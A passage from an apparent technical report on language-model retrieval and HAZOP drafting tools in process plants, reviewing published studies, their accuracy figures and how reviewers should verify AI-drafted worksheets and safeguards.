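Most of the improvement came from a simple filter that identified which document and version a question was about and searched only there. It raised one model's share of correct answers from 40.5% with ordinary retrieval to 85.5%. A plant's filter should search only current revisions unless the user asks for earlier ones. This works only if the document controllers have marked every superseded sheet.

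Questions about changes, such as "When did the trip move from 95% to 75%?", are harder because answering them may require comparing two data sheets. Stuhlmann and colleagues' full system compares successive versions in advance and stores the differences. When they removed that part, about 88% of the failures on such questions were confident wrong answers, and the rest were refusals.

### Writing the answer

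By this point the model has perhaps five passages, some of which may be irrelevant. Suppose one comes from the fire pump bypass procedure, which lets the maintenance supervisor authorise a bypass. The model could combine this with the tower's procedure and wrongly name the supervisor as the person who may bypass the tower's trip. The citation would lead to a real, current document, and readers would have to open it to see that it is about pumps.

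If a user asks for a trip setting and a bypass procedure but the library lacks the procedure, the system should give the setting and state that its search found no bypass procedure. Language models often make up the missing information instead. In *Enhancing Process Safety with Graph-RAG Based Decision Support AI chatbot*, Baker and Chacon (2025) describe a chatbot they built to answer questions about a plant's safeguards and outstanding maintenance. They report that when the data lacked the answer, "AI makes up an answer!" The same request also produced different responses, some of which differed in substance.

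Fu and Gabriel dealt with this by having fixed software do the search instead of the language model. In an earlier version, the model chose its own searches and occasionally answered without searching. In the installed version, the model may help classify the question before the search, and it explains the result afterwards. If no component matches the name, the software stops and reports that. On 40 test questions, the installed version scored 94% for correctness and the earlier one 85%. Another language model did the scoring, and all the questions came from templates and concerned the area around one alarm, so the scores are more useful for comparing the two designs than for predicting accuracy at a plant.

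Summaries leave out conditions. For example, "The shift manager may bypass the trip" is true, but it omits the 12-hour limit and the requirement that an operator watch the level. A summary can also hide ambiguity in the original. The trade magazine PTQ (2026) describes the 2018 explosion at a refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, where one instruction was to keep one pressure "a couple of pounds higher" than another. Operators disagreed about whether this set only a minimum or also a maximum. A model might rewrite the instruction as a clear minimum, and the next reader would have no reason to ask whether there was also a maximum.

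### HARNESS at US Department of Energy sites

*HARNESS* (Das, Wiggins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Oak Ridge National Laboratory that searches 65,107 incident reports, injury records and lessons learned from 1990 to 2024. A planner submits a plan for a hazardous job. The system breaks a compound query into simpler ones, rephrases them, searches for similar past events, discards weak matches and re-ranks the rest. A language model then drafts a report on hazards and controls that the plan may have missed, and specialists review the report.

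The researchers tested the search on five work plans and had people grade the results. When the system combined search by meaning with keywords and titles, 92% of the first five documents it returned were relevant, compared with 68% for search by meaning alone. Five plans is a very small sample, and the scores varied widely between them. The combined search's top five also contained only about a quarter of the relevant documents the graders had identified. That may be enough for a planner who wants an example, but not for one who needs to know every way a job has gone wrong before.

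To test the answers, the researchers prepared 100 questions and reference answers from 15 documents. The choice of embedding model alone changed correctness by about 15 percentage points, from 60.1% with the worst model to 75.3% with the best.

The evidence for the finished reports is weaker. GPT-4 graded 20 of them and gave 5 out of 5 for accuracy, but only 3 for completeness and 3 for relevance to the specific job. It compared each report with its work plan, but checking for unsupported claims would require tracing each claim to its incident record. Das and colleagues' conclusion that retrieval effectively prevents such claims is therefore too strong. The completeness score matters more, because the tool is meant to find what the planner overlooked.

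### Registers of safety-critical equipment

Companies also use language models to compile registers of safety-critical equipment, the lists that determine which valves, sensors and detectors get special testing. The software reads engineering documents, applies the company's rules for what counts as critical and proposes entries, ideally citing a source for each. It can then check whether the maintenance system contains the right test for every item.

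*Revolutionising assurance oversight with AI* (Dissanayake, Carydias and Stewart, 2025) describes such work by the engineering consultancy Wood for energy operators in Australia and the Middle East. With specialists checking the results, it reports "up to 100% accuracy" for identifying equipment and up to 80% for linking safety requirements to maintenance tasks, so even in the best case one link in five was wrong or missing. The figures come from Wood, which offers the service.

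Overall accuracy is also a poor measure for a register. If a plant has 2,000 pieces of equipment, 200 of them safety-critical, and the AI misses 10 of those 200 but gets everything else right, it is 99.5% accurate. Yet those ten safeguards, which could include the tower's shutdown valve, may go untested. Reviewers tend to look at the equipment the AI listed, so they should also check a sample of what it left out.

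### Two liquefied natural gas plants

*An Industrial Application of a Large Language Model to Enhancing Asset Integrity* (2025) makes the stronger claim that AI improved safety itself. The study followed two liquefied natural gas plants from January 2024 to January 2025. In June 2024, Site 1 began using a version of ChatGPT to sort incident and maintenance records into categories, such as leaks and equipment trips, and to suggest remedies. Site 2 kept using spreadsheets. Site 1's safety indicators then improved month after month, while Site 2's stayed flat.

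The time saving is plausible. Sorting the records took people about five working days and took the AI 50 to 70 minutes, including validation. The reported accuracy of 92% is less well supported, because it only compares totals. It is the number of entries the AI placed in all the categories (19,458) divided by the number that people had validated (21,046). If the AI had filed 100 leaks as trips and 100 trips as leaks, the totals would have stayed the same. Finding such errors would require comparing the entries one by one.

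Comparing two plants cannot show that the AI caused the improvement, because any other change at Site 1 around June would look the same in the data. The site might have completed a maintenance shutdown, appointed a new manager or run at lower throughput. Its earlier figures were also poor, and an unusually bad spell often ends by itself. Having thousands of records doesn't help, since they all come from one plant with the AI and one without.

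The counting method may also have changed. In the validation test, the AI counted 6% to 9% fewer events than people did in every category. If Site 1 relied on AI counts after June, some of its improvement could come from events the AI missed. A stronger study would introduce the tool at several plants on randomly chosen dates and have people count incidents the same way at all of them.

The suggested remedies were also rather general. For a vessel that overflowed after its level control failed, the AI recommended a second level sensor, an automatic shutdown and regular calibration checks. This is sensible advice for almost any vessel, including the example tower, but an engineer would still have to find out which of these measures were already in place.

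### Measuring the tool on the plant's own questions

A plant can't rely on these figures for its own library, so it needs its own test. The best questions come from engineers, technicians and operators who write them before seeing what the tool can do. Questions that a language model generates from the documents tend to repeat their wording, which probably makes the search look better than it is. Experts prepared 26 questions about faults at six production stations to test *SuSi-RAG*, a maintenance assistant. The right document came first for 18 of them, or 69% (*SuSi-RAG*, 2026), but with so few questions the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 84%.

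The set should include the cases that cause trouble: superseded revisions, similar tags, values in tables, facts that appear only on drawings, and questions with no answer in the library. Bakhtiari, Bashiri and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial-Instruction*, deliberately pair some questions with irrelevant passages, which tests whether a model ignores them. For each question, an engineer records the correct answer and the current document that contains it. The plant can then measure four things:

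| Measure | How to count it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Right passage found | Share of questions for which the model receives the correct passage from the current revision | The model may ignore or misread the passage |
| Claims supported | Share of claims in the answers that the cited passage supports | The cited document may be out of date or about other equipment |
| Correct refusals | Share of unanswerable questions that the tool declines to answer | A tool that refuses everything scores 100%, so count wrong refusals too |
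| Correct answer | An engineer's grade, for example from 0 to 3, against the recorded answer | A correct answer may have come from the wrong document |

The technician's question shows why one measure isn't enough. The citation fully supports the answer "95%, according to the tower data sheet", but the answer is dangerously wrong. Support scores can also be low. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that ordinary retrieval scored 60.8 out of 100 for supported facts in a test on engineering questions. Having the model check its own draft raised the score to 71.4, which still left more than a quarter of the facts unsupported.

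Another language model can do much of the grading if people check a sample. Stuhlmann and colleagues checked 306 graded answers by hand and estimated that 2.5% of the answers their automatic grader accepted were wrong and 5.5% of those it rejected were right. For trip settings and bypass rules, an engineer should grade every answer. A plant needs more test questions if it has to demonstrate a smaller error rate.

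### Opening the controlled document

Whatever the scores, the user opens the controlled document (the approved current copy in the plant's document system) before acting on an answer. The user checks that the tag, revision and units are right and reads the conditions stated with the number. An answer does not replace a procedure, so someone who bypasses the trip works from the bypass procedure itself, following its steps in order and getting the required signatures, even if the tool has just summarised it correctly.

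The same applies when AI rewrites procedures. PTQ describes refineries converting old documents into a digital format, with over 90% of sections and statements matching the original. That could leave almost one statement in ten to correct, so experts compare each converted text with its source before anyone uses it. *Artificial Intelligence and Process Safety*, an essay by a practitioner, suggests asking whether you would sign your name to the output if you knew an experienced investigator would review it after an accident.

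People may stop opening the source document once they have seen the tool be right a hundred times, which is a form of automation bias. Improving the tool's accuracy can then lead users to miss more errors. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions and gets 5% wrong, and users open the source for 90% of the answers and always spot the error when they do. They miss 5 of the 50 wrong answers. If a better version gets only 2% wrong, but users open the source for just half of the answers, they miss 10 of the 20 wrong answers.

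Neither the HARNESS paper nor the study of the two gas plants reports how often users opened the source. Fu and Gabriel have no usage figures either, because the power plants' rules prevent the system from sending such data out. A plant can collect its own figures by having the tool log whether a user opened the cited page and for how long. It can then compare the first month with the sixth, separately for questions about trips and bypasses. A log can't show whether the person read the page properly. To test that, a trainer can put a few wrong answers into a practice copy of the tool that isn't used for live work, and count how many of these errors experienced users catch.

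If technicians check the tool's answers less often over time, another on-screen reminder is unlikely to restore the habit for long. Withholding the number is more reliable. When a technician asks for the trip setting for LT-202, the tool can open the current trip schedule at that row so that the technician reads the value there.

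## Drafting hazard studies with language models

A technician can check a trip setting from a retrieval tool against the trip schedule. A HAZOP team has no equivalent reference for an AI-drafted worksheet, because the team is meeting to produce that worksheet. The team has to judge every row against the drawings, the plant and its own experience, and then work out which rows are missing.

### From drawing to worksheet

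The software first needs a description of the plant's equipment and how the pipes connect it. The quickest way to provide this is to show the model an image of the P&ID, but models find labels on a drawing more reliably than they follow its lines. HAZOP.AI, a tool from the consultancy Salus Technical, at first avoided drawings and had users type in the equipment, chemicals and operating conditions. *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room*, by the company's founder, Jamieson, reports that users found the typing slow and error-prone and called it the biggest obstacle to using the tool.

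A third way is to give the model a structured version of the drawing. *Talking like Piping and Instrumentation Diagrams (P&IDs)* (2025), from Delft University of Technology, uses DEXPI, a data model for such drawings, to turn P&IDs into a graph of equipment and connections that a language model can query. The Delft group mentions AI-assisted HAZOP as a future use. Refining India (2025) describes a commercial product, hpad, that builds a similar model of the plant from a written description and then runs the HAZOP on it.

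Next, the software divides the plant into nodes and pairs each parameter with each guide word. Ordinary code can do the pairing without skipping a combination. For each combination, such as "more level" in the bottom of the tower, the language model receives a description of the node's equipment, purpose and operating limits. It proposes causes, a consequence for each cause, the safeguards it can find in the documents, and perhaps an action.

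Simulation can replace some of this reasoning. In Equinor's *Automated HAZOP from STID and Simulation*, an engineer or an AI agent extracts the nodes and safeguards from the plant's documents and supplies a process model for NeqSim, a simulation program. The software copies the model, introduces one failure, such as a valve stuck closed or a pump trip, into each copy, and records the effects on pressure, temperature and the mass balance. Each row of the worksheet lists its source documents and simulation status.

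If the tower's drain valve stuck shut, a suitable simulation would show the liquid rising and roughly how long the tower would take to fill. But it can only show effects on equipment in the model. If the model stops at the relief valve, the simulation won't show the drum downstream overflowing.

### One prompt or many

The crudest method is to give the model the drawing and ask for a HAZOP in a single prompt. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, such prompts often give inconsistently structured results that engineers find hard to trace.

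Most developers therefore split the work into steps. HAZOP.AI lists the equipment, summarises the chemicals, retrieves relevant incidents, identifies the causes of each incident and suggests questions that might prevent a repeat. Each step has its own accuracy check. Jamieson writes that the results improved dramatically over a five-day development session, but that a little hallucination always remained. The model would propose a failure that wasn't credible, or draw a conclusion that its information could not support.

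In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, Liang and Sin (2026) describe a multi-step workflow they built at the Technical University of Denmark, which produces about 200 worksheet rows for one process in 20 minutes. They had few industrial HAZOPs for comparison, so they compared different workflows with each other and asked experts for a qualitative assessment. The results show that the workflow is fast, but not how many of the rows a plant could use.

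*AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), presented at the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, describes a method that combines multi-step prompts with worked examples and instructions to reason in stages. The team tried it on a portable system for producing drinking water, and people who knew the system reviewed the results for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. They present the method as help for the early stages of hazard identification and advise caution. A portable water unit is also a much easier test than a refinery tower with a relief system.

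Splitting the work lets mistakes in early steps carry into later ones. If the first step records that the drain valve opens when it loses its air supply, and the real valve closes, every cause and consequence based on that record is wrong. The model may also fail to use what it has already produced. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found this with ChatGPT and Gemini when using two methods other than HAZOP. One was systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control actions. Qi, Zhao and colleagues, in *Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, earlier found that prompts written specifically for STPA gave more pertinent results, although ChatGPT's analyses still tended to be conservative and less comprehensive.

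Retrieving past studies and incidents gives the model better material than general knowledge. At Texas City, it might have shown the 1998 HAZOP team the 1994 overfill, which the team did not consider. But retrieval also passes on the gaps in old studies. Tew and Bridges estimate in *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* that most studies address less than 10% of the hazards of start-up, shutdown and similar operations. They work for a consultancy that sells training in these studies, so they have an interest in finding faults. If their estimate is even roughly right, a model that imitates past worksheets will include little about start-up, which is when the Texas City tower overfilled.

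Some systems use several cooperating agents, for example one that proposes scenarios, one that criticises them and one that checks them against the drawing. This helps most when the agents have different information. Two copies of the same model reading the same image tend to make the same mistake, much as two alarms on one transmitter both fail when the transmitter does.

Using different models avoids some of that, but comparing their answers is hard. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built an STPA tool that has several models analyse the same system. Their first version reported total disagreement because the models had given the same controllers different names. Matching by shared words worked better, but it still found 43 to 61 percentage points fewer matches than a method that compares meanings.

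### A worksheet that reads like an expert's

The most informative test on a process plant is *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* by Lee, Park and colleagues (2026). They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same P&ID and standard prompt. Each model wrote worksheets running to dozens of pages without human help, and the researchers compared these with one prepared by experts.

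All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but similarity is a different measure from validity, and only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid.

The similarity score is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. When F1 compares texts, precision is the share of the AI's text that has a match in the expert's, and recall is the share of the expert's text that has a match in the AI's. The formula is:

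F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A wrong sentence can score highly on a simple version that counts matching words. Suppose the expert writes "drain valve fails shut while the feed pump runs, so the tower fills with liquid", and the AI writes the same sentence with "open" in place of "shut". Fourteen of the fifteen words match in both directions, so precision, recall and F1 are all 93%, but a tower whose drain valve has failed open will empty. Scores based on the meanings of words instead of their spelling can also be high for two such sentences, because "open" and "shut" occur in similar contexts. HAZOP worksheets also repeat a small stock of phrases, so two studies of different plants can look alike.

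A scenario is valid only if its cause is possible on the equipment being studied and its consequence follows from that cause. A single wrong word can make a scenario invalid while barely changing its similarity score.

Gemini wrote the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet. If between 19% and 37% of them were valid, the team would keep 7 to 13 and reject more than 20. The drafts cost almost nothing to generate (Llama was the cheapest, at about one US cent per worksheet), so nearly all the expense is the time people spend reviewing them.

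The models were also weak on safeguards. Gemini again produced the most, 1.79 per deviation, but the models relied heavily on procedural measures, the least reliable kind in CSB's ranking. On the tower, recommending that operators follow the level procedure more carefully adds little, because the LOPA already counts the operator's response.

Lee and colleagues tested four older models with one P&ID and one prompt, so the figure of 19% to 37% is a poor guide to what a plant would get now from a newer model and a multi-step workflow. The gap between similarity and validity matters more for anyone choosing a tool, because a supplier can report that its drafts are "90% similar to expert studies" without showing that any of the scenarios are valid.

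### What newer tests add

Dokas's benchmark *From hallucinations to hazards* (2026) tests consistency, which most benchmarks ignore. In a pilot, Dokas ran models through safety-critical scenarios three times. According to SynergenOG's *AI in HAZOP*, the models completed the task at a steady rate, but the quality of their analysis varied between runs, and their causal reasoning was poor and unpredictable. Three runs is a small sample, but it is enough to show that one good demonstration proves little. Plant staff can repeat the exercise with little effort by running the same node ten times and counting how often each important scenario appears.

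The largest test with 2026 models comes from the car industry. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from real hazard workshops, all concerning a vehicle that accelerates or applies torque when it shouldn't. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model saw three worked examples and then had to describe the hazard and rate its risk.

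The models named the people at risk almost perfectly, with most scores above 0.95 out of 1. They were much worse at describing how the fault would lead to harm in the given traffic situation, with a best score of 0.20. Wu and colleagues call the hazard descriptions plausible, which is consistent with the Lee result because a plausible description can still get the causal chain wrong.

The models also rated risk poorly. Under the car industry's standard, engineers determine a safety class by rating how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. The best model scored 0.261 for the class on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes so that rare, serious classes count as much as common, mild ones. The best accuracy was 53%, though a model can raise its accuracy by favouring the most common class. Two engineers reviewing the cases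 independently had agreed on about 90% of the ratings and descriptions.

The models made more dangerous errors when asked to write out their reasoning. They wrongly classed 41.0% of the cases that needed special safety measures as needing none, compared with 14.9% when they were not asked to do so. This is a problem for anyone who relies on explanations to catch errors, because a written explanation may reassure a reviewer.

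Ratings for cars don't transfer directly to a chemical plant, which has different hazards and its own risk matrix. But the models' most common rating error was about whether people could control the situation, and a HAZOP team has to make a similar judgement when it decides whether an operator could stop the tower from overfilling in time.

### How a drafted row goes wrong

**Invented equipment** is the easiest error to find. A draft might list a high-level switch that isn't on any drawing, and software can catch this by comparing every tag in the worksheet with the plant's equipment list. Tetteh and colleagues describe a similar fault, in which a model cites a safety standard that doesn't exist or doesn't apply. A tag check won't detect a real instrument in the wrong role, such as a control transmitter listed as the shutdown sensor.

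**Missed interactions between sections** are harder. The tower's bottom section and the relief drum may be in different nodes, and if the software handles each node separately, the row for "more level" ends at the relief valve. The row for the drum might list "more flow from upstream" without mentioning liquid. Both rows would seem reasonable, but neither would describe the accident. Kaya and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Gemini, when working alone, failed to apply the systems thinking that this scenario needs. It helps to follow every pipe that leaves a node into the next one, and software can do this if it has the drawing as data.

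**Generic consequences** come first in Miller and Lakhani's list of omissions by human teams, and a model that learns from those teams' studies may well write them too. A quick test is whether the consequence would still be true if pasted into another vessel's row. For the tower, the row should also state how soon liquid would leave the flare stack and who would be nearby.

**Safeguards that do not exist** are the most harmful error because people lower the calculated risk to account for them. Many towers have an automatic shutdown on high level, so a model may list one for a tower that has none. In the LOPA example, listing a nonexistent shutdown makes the accident frequency look 100 times lower than it is, and nobody would recommend installing the missing shutdown.

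**Wrong risk ranking** affects which scenarios go on to LOPA. If the draft rates a tower overfill as a minor spill, the scenario may never get that far. If it rates everything as severe, the team spends days on calculations it doesn't need. Given the SAFARI results, the team should set the ranking itself and leave that column blank in the draft.

### Scenarios nobody wrote down

An omission is harder to find than any of these errors because there is no row to check. A reviewer can check a false statement about the drain valve against the drawing, but to notice a missing scenario they have to think of it independently, which is the work the draft was supposed to save. A long, tidy worksheet also looks complete, so a team that reads it first may search less widely.

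Validity scores don't measure how many scenarios the AI missed. If a node has 50 important scenarios and the AI drafts only 40 of them, every row can be valid while a fifth of the scenarios are missing.

The STPA tool by Tetteh and colleagues solves part of this. For every control action, the software creates a blank for each of the four ways the action could be unsafe, and the model must fill the blank or justify why it doesn't apply. In their tests, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system. A HAZOP tool can do the same for every combination of node, parameter and guide word. "More level" would then always get a row, but the model could still list a stuck valve as a cause and miss a stuck transmitter.

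Engineers can estimate how many scenarios the tool misses by trying it on a unit whose history they know well. They list the scenarios from past studies, incident reports and operators' accounts, keep that list out of the tool's document store, and count how many of those scenarios appear in the draft.

The team can also estimate how many scenarios are missing by comparing two independent lists. Suppose the team finds 20 scenarios for a node without seeing the draft, the AI finds 15 valid ones, and 10 appear on both lists. The AI found half of the team's scenarios, so if it also found half of all scenarios, there are about 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, which leaves about five missing. The number missing is probably higher, because models are trained on the same kinds of studies that engineers learn from and are likely to miss the same things.

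### How much time a draft saves

Kenexis' *Improving HAZOP Quality and Decreasing Time Using Large Language Models* claims that a language model can reduce the time for a HAZOP by more than 50%. People hold the discussion, software transcribes it, and the model turns the transcript into a worksheet, which is a different task from drafting the study. Kenexis, which sells HAZOP software, bases the figure on a comparative case study and reports that quality stayed the same or improved. The claim is believable for a team that used to wait while someone typed. The transcript still needs checking, since transcribing "can't" as "can" may reverse a statement about a valve.

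When a model drafts the study from the drawing, the team reviews rows instead of writing them. This saves time only if the team can reject bad rows much faster than it could have written good ones. If a team spends five minutes on each of Liang and Sin's 200 rows, the review takes nearly 17 hours. If only 37% of the rows are valid, as in the best case in the Lee study, more than ten of those hours go to rows the team discards.

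Developers have a good argument that language models can make hazard studies more thorough, whether or not they save hours. People get tired, and the eightieth node on a Thursday afternoon gets less attention than the first one on Monday. Alhadiyah, who works for a petrochemical company in Kuwait, argues that AI applies the same logic to every node and covers more of the plant. Jamieson adds that a tool can raise relevant incidents and questions that nobody in the room remembers. Experienced engineers are retiring, so without the tool these may not come up at all. Jamieson would use the language model to interpret the input and present the answer, and a database to supply the facts.

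Tools that run fixed rules are easier to justify than language models, whose results can change between runs. But a consistent tool also misses the same kinds of hazards at every node. Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur (2024) looked at 18 products in *Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools* and found only two that used AI. One was HAZOP.AI, which became less accurate when users moved away from its supplied examples. The other was HAZOP Assistant from the Norwegian company Kairos, which traces failures through a model of the plant's functions and cost from $5,000 a month. Its users were mostly positive but still needed experienced people to interpret complex scenarios. The market has changed since then, but a buyer can still ask how a tool performs on a process that its developer didn't choose.

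Walter Frank, a process-safety consultant, accepts that companies are losing knowledge and that AI might help to fill the gap. But he objects in *AI and Process Safety* (2024) that its answers contain errors and omissions, and he says less experienced staff should be especially cautious. The people who would gain most from the help are therefore the least able to see when it is wrong. Frank tested models that are now old. Newer ones probably make fewer obvious mistakes, but the mistakes that remain are harder for a beginner to spot.

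The disagreement is about whether a team with AI finds more of the real hazards than the same team would without it. Similarity scores, rows per minute and hours saved don't measure this. A fair test would have comparable teams study the same unit, some with the tool and some without, and count the valid scenarios each team found and the false safeguards it accepted.

Finding more scenarios would not be enough by itself, either. Taylor (2025), in *Using Accident Anatomy Analysis and Small Language Models*, followed up risk analyses of 105 process plants made over 36 years. The plants had 82 major accidents, which killed 168 people. In half of the accidents, the analysis had predicted what happened. If AI saves a site a week of meetings, the site may best spend that week closing old recommendations.

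### Where to start

Preparing for the study is a good first task for a language model because the team finds mistakes before they affect a decision. A model can propose node boundaries, list missing data sheets and collect reports of incidents at similar towers. Purdue University's *HAZOP Automation/Augmentation with AI* also suggests using AI to develop process safety information and to record, summarise and translate the team's discussion.

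Consistency checks also suit language models, because a person can look up what each finding refers to and rule out a false one in a few minutes. A check might find that two rows give different settings for the same alarm, that an action has no owner, or that a scenario relies entirely on procedures. Parham (2026), in *Safety System Complexity*, describes a system that links P&IDs, hazard studies, change records and incident reports, lists the inconsistencies between them, and cites the evidence for each answer.

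Language models are less suited to sorting the results of hazard studies than they might seem. *Evaluating the Limitations of Generative AI in the Analysis of PHA Recommendations* (2025) describes an attempt to use AI to find trends in 800 recommendations. The AI could not categorise them consistently and missed patterns that take specialist knowledge to recognise, although it showed some promise for simple engineering evaluations during a study.

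Restudying an existing HAZOP comes next, and CEP Magazine's *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Process Safety Studies* recommends it as the starting point for AI in hazard studies, initially with rule-based systems. The team already has a worksheet that people wrote and reviewed, so the AI only has to find what has changed. For the tower, it could compare the last five years of management-of-change records with the old study and flag that no row reflects the switch to a lighter liquid. The team would still have to look for hazards that the original study missed, because comparing the study with change records won't reveal them.

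Drafting a first study for a new plant is the hardest use because there is no earlier worksheet, no operating history and often no final drawing. A plant that wants to try it can begin with a few low-hazard nodes and have a team study the same nodes without the draft.

### What the team leader verifies

A piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID) can show that a safeguard is part of the design, but not that it currently works. In 2013, a reboiler (a heat exchanger that boils liquid for a distillation tower) exploded at the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, killing two workers and injuring 167. *Using AI to Unlock PHA Data Potential and Uncover Hidden Hazards* (Asekomhe, 2026) explains that someone had inadvertently heated the reboiler while it was offline and isolated from its relief device. An AI that saw the relief device on the P&ID would have listed it as a safeguard, and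 a human team that didn't inspect the plant might have done the same.

Equinor requires people to confirm the node boundaries, equipment names and simulated failures before they accept a worksheet, and to review failed simulations by hand. They must also confirm that each safeguard is independent, specific, effective, auditable and available. LOPA may count a safeguard only if it has traceable evidence and a performance standard. For the tower's "more level" row, the team leader's checks could look like this:

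| Entry in the draft | Check in the drawings and records | Check at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Node: bottom of the tower | The node includes every pipe in and out, and the relief path continues into another node | Temporary hoses or bypasses that the P&ID doesn't show |
| Cause: drain valve stays shut | Which way the valve moves when it loses air or its signal | Whether operators run the valve by hand during start-up |
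| Consequence: liquid leaves the flare stack | The drum's capacity and the flow that the relief system can carry | Roads, vehicles and occupied buildings near the stack |
| Safeguard: high-level alarm | The alarm has its own sensor, and its setting matches the approved one | The alarm works, and an operator can respond in time |
| Safeguard: automatic shutdown | Separate sensor, logic and valve, with a recent test record | Nobody has bypassed it |
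| Safeguard: relief valve | The designers sized it and the drum for liquid as well as vapour | The isolation valve beside it is open and secured |

The leader can delegate these checks, but each needs a named person and a date. Every safeguard that LOPA will count needs checking, not just a sample, because one false entry can invalidate the result. Equinor also tells teams to record their decisions, action owners and due dates separately from the generated text, so that an engineer reading the study five years later can tell which entries people agreed on.

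## Whether people or the AI should analyse first

Even if a team leader checks every row of an AI draft, the AI has still decided which rows the team sees first. The team could instead study the tower by itself and look at the AI's rows afterwards, or the team and the AI could work separately and compare lists. Siddique's mathematical model, published in March 2026, compares arrangements like these. Siddique worries about what a draft keeps people from considering, and calls this effect the "competence shadow".

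The numbers in the model are plausible values that Siddique chose for illustration, and nobody has measured them in safety work. They can be used to see which assumptions matter, but not to predict how many hazards a real team would find.

### Four arrangements

Two probabilities recur in the formulas, and this report uses simpler letters for them than Siddique does. H, set at 0.85, is the chance that one person working unaided finds a given hazard. A, set at 0.65, is the chance that the AI finds it.

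**The AI drafts and people review.** Siddique considers this the default in current research and practice. In an example from the US nuclear industry, experts reviewed an AI-written chapter of a safety analysis and judged it an acceptable technical first draft (National Reactor Innovation Center, *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, 2026).

To derive the formula, take a single hazard. The AI finds it with chance A, and the model assumes that reviewers then keep it. If the AI misses it, a reviewer may still find it, but four effects reduce the usual chance H:

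- F (framing) is 0.8, because the draft narrows the range of failures that reviewers consider to 80%.
- B (attention) is 0.3, because reviewers spend 70% of their effort checking existing rows and only 30% looking for new ones.
- D (disagreement) is 0.7, because reviewers keep only 70% of the findings that conflict with the AI's.
- T (time) is 0.6, because managers cut the time for the study by 40%.

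A reviewer therefore finds a hazard that the AI missed with chance F × B × D × T × H, which is 0.086. The chance that n reviewers all miss it is (1 − F × B × D × T × H)ⁿ. Adding the hazards the AI finds to those the reviewers rescue gives:

Share found = A + (1 − A) × [1 − (1 − F × B × D × T × H)ⁿ]

With one reviewer, that is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086, or 68%. The same person working alone with full time would find 85%.

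**People and the AI work separately, then combine their lists.** Nobody sees the AI's output during the analysis, so it can't steer them. But people and AI may share blind spots. R is how strongly their misses go together (0.3), and S is the chance of a shared blind spot (0.4):

Share found = 1 − R × S − (1 − R) × (1 − H)ⁿ × (1 − A)

With three people, this gives 88%.

**The AI does only clerical work.** It formats the worksheet and checks cross-references, and people do all the analysis. The risk is that a clerical task turns out to involve judgement, as when the AI tidies two similar causes into one and a real failure disappears. E is the chance of such a mistake (0.03) and L is the share of hazards it affects (0.5):

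Share found = H × (1 − E × L)

The result is 84%, slightly below the unaided 85%. What the company gains is time.

**People analyse first and the AI looks for gaps.** C is the share of the AI's valid additions that the team accepts (0.7). V is how far the team's list narrows the AI's own search (0.3):

Share found = H + (1 − H) × C × (1 − V) × A

This gives 90%, the highest figure of the four.

### Checking the arithmetic

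Siddique also calculates what share of hazards the AI must find for drafting first to be no worse than one person working alone. The printed answer is 0.74, but Siddique's own formula gives 0.84. If the AI finds 74% of hazards, the reviewed draft would include only 76%, nine points fewer than the person would find alone. Under these assumptions, the AI has to be almost as good as the person for drafting first to do no harm.

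The 88% for separate lists mostly reflects the number of people. The calculation uses three analysts, while the 68% for reviewing a draft uses one. Removing the AI from the separate-lists formula lowers the result only from 87.9% to 87.8%. With the AI and one analyst, the formula gives 84%. The formula also subtracts shared blind spots on top of each person's ordinary misses, so for one analyst without the AI it gives 77.5% instead of the 85% the model assumes elsewhere.

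The 90% figure for having people analyse first doesn't account for time pressure. Siddique writes that a shortened schedule would affect the team's first analysis, but the formula has no term for this effect. The table applies the same 40% cut to every arrangement by multiplying H by 0.6.

| Arrangement | Found with full time | Found with 40% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 85% | 51% |
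| AI drafts, one person reviews | 70% | 68% |
| Separate lists, one person and the AI | 84% | 76% |
| Separate lists, three people and the AI | 88% | 85% |
| AI does clerical work only | 84% | 50% |
| One person first, then the AI | 90% | 67% |

Analysing first is far better than reviewing a draft if people have the full time, but about equal if their time is cut. In the model, a person who analyses first needs about 92% of the normal time for the combined result to match the unaided 85%. The model crudely assumes that the number of hazards found falls in proportion to the time. People probably find the obvious hazards early, so a shorter study would lose fewer than 40% of the hazards. Still, a company that changes the order and shortens the meeting could lose most of what the new order gains.

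The two-point difference between people first and three separate lists means little, because the separate-lists formula assumes that 12% of hazards are invisible to everyone and the people-first formula has no such limit.

### Do reviewers stop looking?

The case against having the AI draft first depends on how much of their ability reviewers keep once they have a draft. Siddique multiplies four effects and so assumes they keep about 10%. If they kept 67%, drafting first would match a person working unaided. The attention figure lowers the result most, from 89% to 72% on its own.

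Siddique calls for controlled studies of safety engineers working under each arrangement. The closest test so far comes from software. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and asked 29 developers, averaging 11 years' experience, to find them. The developers started some reviews from nothing, some from a review written by GPT-4, and some from a review that was presented as automatic and listed every planted fault. The analysis covered 24 reviews of each kind.

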